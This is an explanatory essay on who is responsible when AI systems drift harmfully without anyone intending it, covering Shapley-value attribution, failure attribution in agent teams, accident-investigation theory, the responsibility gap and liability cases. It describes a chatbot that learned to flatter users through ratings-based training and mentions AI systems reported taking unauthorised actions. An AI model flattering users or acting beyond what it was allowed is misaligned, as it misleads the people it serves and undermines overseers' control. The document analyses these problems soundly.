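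The two totals differ because of interaction effects. A and B together produce 8 points, 6 more than the sum of what each produces alone, and those 6 points cannot be attributed to either one alone. B and C together produce 2 extra points, and having all three present adds another 2.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, gives each part a share, and the shares add up to the total. The investigator adds the parts one at a time in every possible order, records how much each part changes the total, and averages those changes for each part.

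| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 3.67 | 6.67 | 1.67 |

Apart from rounding, the averages add up to 12. For any number of parts, n, the share of part i is

share of i = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

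where the sum covers every group S that doesn't include i, s is the number of parts in S, and v is the drift a group produces. Researchers have used the Shapley value to allocate responsibility among agents, as *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes.

*MACIE* (2025) applies the Shapley value to groups of AI agents and lists three conditions that the value meets: the shares add up to the total effect, identical parts get identical shares, and a part's shares of two separate outcomes can be added together. Shapley proved that this is the only division that meets these conditions and also gives nothing to a part that never makes a difference.

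These are conditions for a fair division, and no measurement of the company could confirm or refute them. In this example, they split every interaction effect equally among the parts involved, so A and B each get 3 of their joint 6 points. Someone could object that B should get more, since ratings do some harm alone and an agreeable model does none. Someone else might prefer to assign each part the drift it added when it was adopted. If the company adopted ratings first, then the agreeable model, then monthly releases, B would get 2 points, A would get 6 and C would get 4, which also adds up to 12.

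A manager deciding what to fix should look at the but-for effects rather than the Shapley shares. Ending the pressure to release would reduce drift by 4 points, though the Shapley share of that pressure is only 1.67.

### Obstacles in a real company

The example assumes that someone can rerun the company eight times. Ten parts would need 1,024 runs, and the interactions between them can be hard to foresee. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) studies a simulated payment system in which messages arrive late, arrive twice or go missing, and an agent has to decide what to do about an order. In 27.8% of episodes, the effects of individual faults did not add up to their joint effect. In some, either of two faults was enough to cause the loss, so repairing one changed nothing, and checking one fault at a time would have wrongly ruled out both. The fault that swaps messages seemed never to happen when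 studied alone. With the other faults present, it accounted for a fifth of the deliveries that moved, because delays had bunched messages together and made swaps possible.

A second difficulty is that the parts adapt to one another. In the example, starting with a blunt model cuts drift from 12 points to 4. But if the company switched to one later and kept training on ratings, the flattery might return within a year, as in the replacement test.

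The better a system optimises, the less its results change when it loses a part that the rest can replace. The but-for test counts something as a cause only if the result would not have happened without it. Under this test no particular model caused the flattery, even though a model wrote every flattering reply, because the next version would have flattered users too. The same problem arises when Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's rock would have broken if hers had missed.

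Halpern and Pearl mostly use models without feedback. They point out that an investigator can date events, so that March's ratings affect April's chatbot, which affects April's ratings. But three parts over 24 months make 72 dated events, with about 4.7 × 10²¹ combinations.

Causes also work at different speeds, and the slow ones are easier to miss. An investigator who lists everything OpenAI changed in April 2025 will find the thumbs signal but could miss the company's interest in return visits, which had been growing for two years. Experiments also tend to miss slow causes. A two-week trial can detect a new model's effect on users, but it is too short to detect users gradually getting used to praise.

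When drift comes from selection, there may be no decision to trace it to. OpenAI's engineers produced many candidates and selected HH through trials, so an investigator could identify who approved HH but might never find anyone who chose flattery. Tracing drift is even harder in a market, because the average can move as some companies outgrow others, as in the Price equation example. To explain such a change, an investigator would need to know about the versions and companies that lost, and records of those are the least likely to have been kept.

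The results also depend on how the investigator divides the system into parts. In the example, B requires both users who reward flattery and a company that chooses versions by ratings, and neither has any effect without the other. If the investigator counts these as two parts, each gets a Shapley share of 4.17 points, so their combined share is 8.33 instead of 6.67. The agreeable model's share falls from 3.67 to 2.5 and release pressure's from 1.67 to 1.17, though nothing about the company has changed. A firm that supplied the model would therefore have a reason to argue for counting them separately.

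Leaving part of the system out of the analysis is worse. In one of Sharma's examples, the message confirming a payment goes missing, so the payment appears to have failed and the agent closes the case. Sharma ran a method that could test only changes to the agent's actions. It attributed all $114,383.40 of the losses caused by faulty messages to the agent, and correcting the actions it picked out recovered none of the money. Sharma says this was inevitable, because the method had no way to identify a message as the cause. Anyone who investigated the chatbot company by testing only different models would likewise have to conclude that the model was at fault. Sharma's agents followed fixed scripts, so the simulation could repeat each episode exactly with one message restored, but nobody can replay users' behaviour that way.

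Finally, companies hold most of the evidence. The public knows about the GPT-4o update because OpenAI chose to explain it and employees talked, some of them anonymously. Governments can demand more. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* reports that in June 2026 a group of 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena covering sycophancy, user engagement and retention, among other subjects. Investigators may learn from internal documents what managers knew when they released a model, but not what a different reward signal would have produced, unless engineers ran that experiment at the time or kept what someone would need to run it now.

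### Tracing failures in teams of AI agents

Software can record every message between AI agents, which should make teams of them easier to investigate than companies. But one agent's output often becomes another's input, so errors can grow as they pass along and become difficult to attribute (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026, *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*).

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could find the source of a failure by reading the record of the run. They collected 184 failures from 127 teams of agents trying to answer practical questions. They used a but-for test, calling an error decisive if correcting it and adjusting the later steps to match would have turned the failure into a success. If a run contained several decisive errors, they treated the earliest as the cause, which is a convention,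 like the Shapley value's equal split.

Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels. The best automated method picked the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2%. On a hand-designed team of agents, the best score for finding the step was 8.77%. Finding the agent is easier partly because an agent may act many times in one run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a guess can name the wrong step and still name the right agent.

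Researchers have since developed better methods, but finding the faulty step is still harder than finding the responsible agent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best step scores among the methods it compared on Zhang and colleagues' failures, but every method still scored markedly lower on steps than on agents. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), which used a small model, many guesses about the hand-designed team were more than 30 steps away from the faulty one.

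To get more examples with known causes, researchers have started to plant errors themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failures. Its makers inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. The cause of each failure is therefore known, but planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in the same collection that help reveal the answer. In another collection, which mixes planted and natural errors, a simple program that read one turn at a time matched GPT-4.1 overall, doing better on the planted errors and worse on the natural ones. A high score on planted errors may therefore be a poor guide to performance on ordinary failures.

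Natural failures may also have more than one cause, or a cause outside the team. *RecordRoute* (2026) mentions a set of test cases made to study ambiguous attributions. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) collected 100 failures and set aside 12 because the agent's behaviour had not caused them. That makes sense when the goal is to repair agents, but someone investigating a combined system would want to study those 12 as well.

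All these methods look for a step where someone made a mistake. At the chatbot company, each month's choice was reasonable by the rule the managers were using, so even a perfect method of this kind might find nothing.

### How accident investigators approach the problem

The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued in 1997 that the search for a root cause often misleads accident investigators. People throughout an organisation look for cheaper and easier ways to do their work, and together they bring the organisation close to the limit of what is safe. Somebody then makes an ordinary slip that crosses the limit and causes an accident. Even if that person had been more careful, another slip would probably have caused an accident later.

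One of Rasmussen's cases was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized near the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. But the ship's design, the layout of the harbour and the pressure of the timetable also contributed, and the people responsible for each had little idea how their decisions would combine.

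Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a related approach that treats accidents as the result of inadequate control. The investigator first draws a diagram of who is supposed to control what, which instructions they can give and what information they get back. The investigator then works out what each person or body in the diagram was responsible for, what they believed and why their actions seemed sensible at the time.

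In the GPT-4o case, the managers who controlled the release had scores from automated tests, figures from the trial users and opinions from the Model Behavior team. Only members of that team warned them about flattery, and they couldn't stop a release. The managers believed that users liked HH, which was true of the users in the trial. A Leveson-style investigation would recommend measuring flattery and giving someone the power to act on the results. OpenAI promised similar changes, saying it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the trial numbers looked good.

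We can apply Rasmussen's argument by looking at the pressure that remains after such a repair. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and that the newer, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

This kind of analysis doesn't measure how much each part contributed. It also has no rule for where the diagram should end, so an investigator could include OpenAI's investors, its competitors and the regulators who set no rules about flattery. Anyone who already knows that a release went badly will find missing controls, but many of those controls were probably also missing from releases that went well. A fair investigator would draw the same diagram for several successful updates and look for differences.

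### Collecting evidence in advance

Tracing drift is much easier if the company prepares for it, for example by keeping a small, randomly chosen group of users on an old version of the chatbot for a year. These users live through the same news and fashions as those who get the updates, so a difference between the two groups at the end is probably an effect of the updates. The company can then show both groups the same pairs of replies. If users of the updated chatbot choose the flattering reply 65% of the time and users of the old version choose it 55% of the time, the updates have probably changed what people want. The company would have to include people who had stopped using the chatbot, since those who dislike flattery may have left one group faster than the other.

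Staged releases help separate changes that a company would otherwise introduce together. For an update with ten changes, a company needs only 11 versions to find the but-for effect of each change: the full update, and ten versions that each leave out one. If OpenAI had trained a version of HH without the thumbs signal and tried it on some users, it could have measured the signal's effect instead of reporting a probable one. This method misses cases in which either of two changes would be enough to cause the loss. Sharma dealt with those by trying single repairs first, then larger sets, until one removed the loss. In a check of 320 episodes, no set had to contain more than two repairs.

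A company can also swap one part and hold the rest fixed, as Shen and colleagues did when they compared single agents with teams. It should measure the result after a week and again after a year, because the difference would show how far the other parts had adapted.

The easiest preparation is to keep a good record of decisions. For each release, the company would keep every version it considered, with its ratings, the counsellors' reports, any objections and the reason for the final choice. An investigator could then apply the first-year managers' rule of heeding the counsellors to the versions available in the third year. In months when the old rule would have led to a different release, the managers' standards have changed. If it would have led to the same release, and that version is still more flattering than those of the first year, the change came from the versions available. The comparison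 works for only one month at a time, because a different release in January would have led to different versions in February.

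## Who is responsible when no one intended the result

A company with perfect records could work out which decisions made its chatbot drift, but somebody would still have to decide who should apologise, pay and put things right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility overlaps with ideas such as causality, blameworthiness and liability. The person who caused a harm may not be to blame or liable for it.

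At the invented chatbot company, a user who presses thumbs-up for a flattering reply contributes slightly to the drift but does nothing wrong. A manager who releases a version without reading the counsellors' report is to blame for carelessness, even if that version proves harmless. Liability is a legal duty to pay. An investor who buys the company next year will bear the cost of its lawsuits without having caused anything. A duty to repair is a moral duty to put things right. An engineer who learns that her carefully tested code has misled people should fix it and tell them, even if nobody blames her or sues.

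### The problem of many hands

The political scientist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980, when he was writing about government officials. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later applied it to computing. As an argument, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they made a real difference to it and could have foreseen it.
2. In a large organisation, many people each contribute a little, and each sees only part of the work.
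3. An organisation can therefore do serious harm for which nobody in it is to blame.

Thompson thought officials escaped blame too easily this way. A person is no less to blame because others took part, and two thieves who carry off a piano together are each fully guilty. Thompson also rejected the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing, since it doesn't change what the official did.

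The second premise is often true, but somebody usually decides how to divide the work. If the head of the chatbot company gives no department the job of looking out for people like the sister in the quarrel, the head may be to blame for that omission.

*The many-hands and many-causes problems* (Reinhart, 2022) separates the many-hands problem from the many-causes problem, in which harm comes from a combination of factors that nobody anticipated. At the chatbot company, an agreeable model, selection by ratings and pressure to release did far more damage together than separately. Investigators might find no individual mistake there, so it would be more useful to ask whether anyone should have tested the combination.

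### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a further difficulty, which would arise even if one person built and ran the machine. His argument has three premises:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose differently.
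2. A machine that learns while in use changes its behaviour in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict.
3. People often can't supervise such a machine, because it works too fast, has information they lack or would cost too much to watch.

So some of what the machine does is nobody's responsibility. Matthias expected this gap to widen because people would not give up such useful machines.

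One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since delivery, so nobody could have predicted this failure. More recently, Fourie notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported unauthorised and sometimes illegal actions by their AI systems, and that nobody has attributed these actions to the companies or to individual developers.

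Matthias also observed that as programmers lose control over a learning machine, its surroundings, including its users, gain influence over it. This fits the chatbot, since users' ratings shape each new version. But no single user controls the chatbot, while the company can stop training on ratings whenever it likes.

The second premise is weaker than it looks, because a manufacturer can predict that a lift that learns by trial and error will sometimes strand people, even if it can't predict which ones. Matthias accepts in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He treats this as a different point, but for a combined system it is usually the main one. Many people might complain that a company went on rewarding flattery for two years, even if few would complain about a single flattering reply.

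### Blame without intention

People are often to blame for harm they never intended. A driver who looks at a phone and hits a cyclist didn't mean to hurt anyone, but was negligent, which means failing to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand gave a rule for deciding when leaving out a precaution is negligent:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it would reduce the chance of harm, and L is the size of the harm. Suppose a test for flattery would cost the chatbot company $200,000 and reduce the chance of a $50 million harm from 3% to 1%. The test would prevent $1 million of harm on average, which is more than it would cost, so skipping it is negligent, whatever the managers hoped would happen.

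This rule fills much of Matthias's gap, because it requires people to foresee a kind of harm, not each particular failure. It also suits slow drift. The managers might reasonably have missed the danger of training on ratings in the first year, but by the third they had many reports from counsellors and much less excuse. The rule doesn't cover harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, or harm that would have been a greater burden to prevent than to suffer.

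Someone can accept responsibility in advance for harm that no one intends. The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a person of high enough standing could agree to answer for what an autonomous weapon does, even if the agreement were that person's only link to its actions. A chatbot company could ask a senior manager to do the same for each release. The manager would then have a duty to explain and repair any harm, though it is less clear that the agreement could make the manager blameworthy for something unforeseeable. The arrangement would be unfair unless the manager could stop a release. Those who profit from a system are natural candidates for this role, since they can set aside some of the profit for the people it harms.

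Some gaps in responsibility may do no harm. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars. Because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive and there is a sandstorm, nobody is to blame when the vehicle falls into a hole, and the public bears the loss. The philosopher John Danaher argues that people should welcome some gaps, because certain choices are tragic whichever way they go and it can be a relief not to blame anyone. A gap in blame is easier to accept when somebody still compensates the victims and has a reason to prevent the next accident.

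### Holding the company responsible

When courts look only for guilty individuals, they can fail to hold a company responsible, as happened after the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. The official inquiry found a "disease of sloppiness" at every level of the company that ran the ship. But the company's manslaughter trial collapsed in 1990 because prosecutors couldn't show that one of its most senior people was personally guilty, as English law required. In 2007 Parliament created an offence that depends on how badly a company's senior managers organised its work.

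List and Pettit think it can be right to hold a group itself responsible if it faces a choice between better and worse options, can understand and judge them, and has the control to choose. They worry that if only individuals were held responsible, people could set up organisations in which every member has a good excuse. A company may also know more than any one of its employees. In 1987 an American appeal court accepted that jurors could add together what different employees of a bank knew when deciding whether the bank had knowingly broken the law. By the same reasoning, the chatbot company may know that it is rewarding bad advice if the counsellors know the advice is bad and the engineers know the ratings reward it.

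Critics object that this lets individuals escape blame. Fourie cites H. D. Lewis, who argued in 1948 that only individuals act and are responsible for what they do. A practical worry is that a fine on a company reduces its shareholders' wealth, while the managers who made the decision may have left with their bonuses.

List and Pettit reply that a group's responsibility adds to its members' responsibility and doesn't replace it. That answers the objection in principle, but in practice it works only if prosecutors and boards pursue individuals as well. Courts don't have to settle the philosophical dispute first. As Fourie points out, the law already lets a company own property, sign contracts and be sued without requiring it to be a moral agent.

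### A system that nobody can sue

Neither argument works as well for the combined system of company, chatbot and users. The company and its users together do not fit the idea of a group agent well, because the users have no shared procedure for judging what their ratings do. The combined system also has no bank account, no address and nobody who could apologise on its behalf.

The users' part in the drift doesn't excuse the company much. Most users couldn't have known that their ratings would train the chatbot to flatter other people, and if any one of them had stopped rating, almost nothing would have changed. The company designed the button, collected the ratings and could see their combined effect. Many of the users are also among the people harmed. A group that gave false ratings to make the chatbot worse would deserve a real share of the blame.

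Responsibility is harder to assign when a whole market drifts, because there may be no central company. California's supreme court faced a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Many companies had sold DES, a drug taken by pregnant women that later caused cancer in some of their daughters. The daughters usually couldn't show whose pills their mothers had taken. The court let them sue a group of makers that together held a substantial share of the market, with each liable in proportion to its own share. This was fair partly because the pills were identical. Since chatbots differ, a company that had tried to avoid flattery could reasonably refuse to pay for one that hadn't.

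A compensation fund pays for harm without assigning blame. The United States uses a small tax on each dose to pay people injured by certain vaccines, and they don't have to prove that anyone was careless. A tax on chatbot subscriptions could work in a similar way, but if every company paid the same rate, none would save money by being more careful.

### Who people blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open. A light in the control room went out when the system sent the signal to close the valve, whether or not it had closed. The operators misread the situation and took much of the blame.

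An article on AIhub argues that Elish's idea overlooks the errors that the person in the crumple zone continually corrects before they cause harm. People then credit the AI with being reliable. The chatbot company's safety lead could end up in this position. If managers asked her to test only every second version and an untested one did harm, outsiders might still ask why she had missed the problem.

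*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 1,801 participants, on how people divide responsibility in such cases. Participants read about a human who processed bank loans with either a second human or an AI system. An audit then found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminatory lending, but nothing indicated which member had caused it. Participants rated the first human's responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100.

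| Experiment | Whom participants judged | Human paired with AI | Human paired with a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Themselves | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2, minor mistake | An employee | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 | Themselves | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4 | An employee | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| 4 | Themselves | 55.6 | 45.3 |

On average, participants rated the human about 10 points more responsible when the human was paired with an AI. In the second experiment, the effect was similar in size for a serious mistake. Participants also held themselves more responsible, although they had no reason to think the mistake was theirs and people often try to shift blame.

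Participants also thought the AI had less freedom to decide how to act. In the second experiment, this belief statistically accounted for 5.3 points of a 12.2-point effect. Participants' views about whether AI has a mind didn't explain the effect, and neither did feeling threatened by AI. The researchers measured beliefs about freedom but didn't manipulate them, so these beliefs might accompany the judgements without causing them.

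The results fit Elish's account, but the experiments have limits. Participants imagined the situation, the scenarios all concerned bank loans, and the researchers didn't register their plans in advance. More importantly, the sliders in the later experiments ran between two team members, leaving out the bank and the company that built the AI. People who blame an employee more than a machine might blame the bank most of all. The extra 10 points also may not be a mistake, since an AI system can't apologise or pay compensation.

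### How courts divide fault

Courts need rules for cases where several parties cause one harm. Under joint liability, the injured person can collect the full amount from any one defendant, who can then ask the others to contribute. Under comparative fault, a jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault. If the injured person is assigned a share, it reduces what they can recover. The New Mexico Supreme Court's *UJI 13-302F NMRA* (2025), a model form for jurors, includes a question for assigning these percentages, which must total 100.

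California combines the two. Defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills. But each pays only its own share of the damages for suffering and other non-economic harm, under a section of the state's civil code quoted in Alexi's *What is the test for using a special verdict form*.

Suppose a chatbot user suffers $600,000 of economic loss and $400,000 of other harm. Jurors put 60% of the fault on the chatbot company, 30% on the firm that supplied the model and 10% on the user. The supplier is bankrupt.

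| Rule | Company pays | User recovers nothing for |
|---|---|---|
| Joint liability for everything | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| California's mixture | $780,000 | $220,000 |
| Each party pays only its own share | $600,000 | $400,000 |

When one party in a combined system can't pay, the remaining company therefore bears the loss under joint liability, and the person who was hurt bears it under separate shares.

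### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury reached the first verdict in a series of American lawsuits over social media addiction. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., said that she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this had worsened her mental health.

Under Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026), jurors could find Meta, which owns Instagram, negligent without deciding whether it intended harm. They had to decide whether Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram, and whether it knew, or should reasonably have known, that the design was likely to be dangerous to minors. They answered yes to both, and found that Meta had failed to give an adequate warning and that its negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm. In California, a substantial factor need not be the only cause.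 The jurors reached the same conclusions about YouTube.

Meta responded that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Meta could still be responsible even if this is true, because a substantial factor in a harm does not have to be the only one.

Jurors assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, Good Morning America reported. They awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. The punitive damages were $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). The percentages are the jurors' judgement rather than a measurement, because no experiment could have shown how K.G.M.'s life would have gone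 without either product.

The separate *Verdict Form* on damages has lines for only those two companies, so K.G.M. and her parents received no share of the fault, nor did TikTok or Snap, which had settled before the trial. In another Californian case, *Doe v. Coronado Unified School District* (2026), an appeal court upheld a finding that the district had been negligent but ordered a limited retrial because the trial judge had wrongly left the student's parents off the list of those who could share the fault.

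Jurors in K.G.M.'s case also found that both companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud", so it isn't a pure example of harm that nobody intended. One juror told reporters, "We wanted them to feel it". In California, malice can mean consciously disregarding other people's safety, which is more serious than carelessness but doesn't require a wish to hurt anyone.

The companies also relied on Section 230, an American law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. K.G.M.'s lawyers avoided it by focusing on features the companies had built, such as videos that play automatically. The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, rejected the companies' argument and refused a new trial on 9 June, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins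 Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), so a higher court could still overturn the verdict.

The next two cases settled before trial. Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, reports that TikTok, YouTube, Meta and finally Snap had settled with two teenagers by early November, on confidential terms. A settlement can compensate someone without establishing who was at fault, and it can keep a company's internal documents out of a public trial.

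### Chatbots as defective products

A person hurt by a product can often sue over its design without proving that anyone was careless. Under one common test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits compared with a safer design that the maker could practically have used. This test suits harm that nobody intended, because jurors examine the product, not its makers' state of mind. If a company tests many versions of a chatbot and releases one, a rejected version that flattered users less may be evidence that a safer design was practical.

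In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue Character.AI over her son's death, and treated the company's chatbot app as a product for her claims about its design. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that Character.AI has since settled, that Florida has sued OpenAI and that courts have rejected Section 230 as a defence for chatbots. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three more suits accusing OpenAI of negligence. No court has ruled on these allegations.

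Lawmakers have started to address Matthias's gap. Under a California law passed in 2025, a company that developed or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that it didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. The European Union's 2024 directive on product liability counts software as a product, and courts applying it must consider whether a product can keep learning after release. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would let people sue AI developers over defective designs and missing warnings.

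All these rules apply only when someone has an injury that a court will recognise. The sister in the quarrel would probably never learn that a chatbot had made her sibling less willing to apologise, and couldn't prove it if she did. Public authorities can act without such a victim. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case that state prosecutors had brought over harm to children. Meta said it would appeal against that verdict too.
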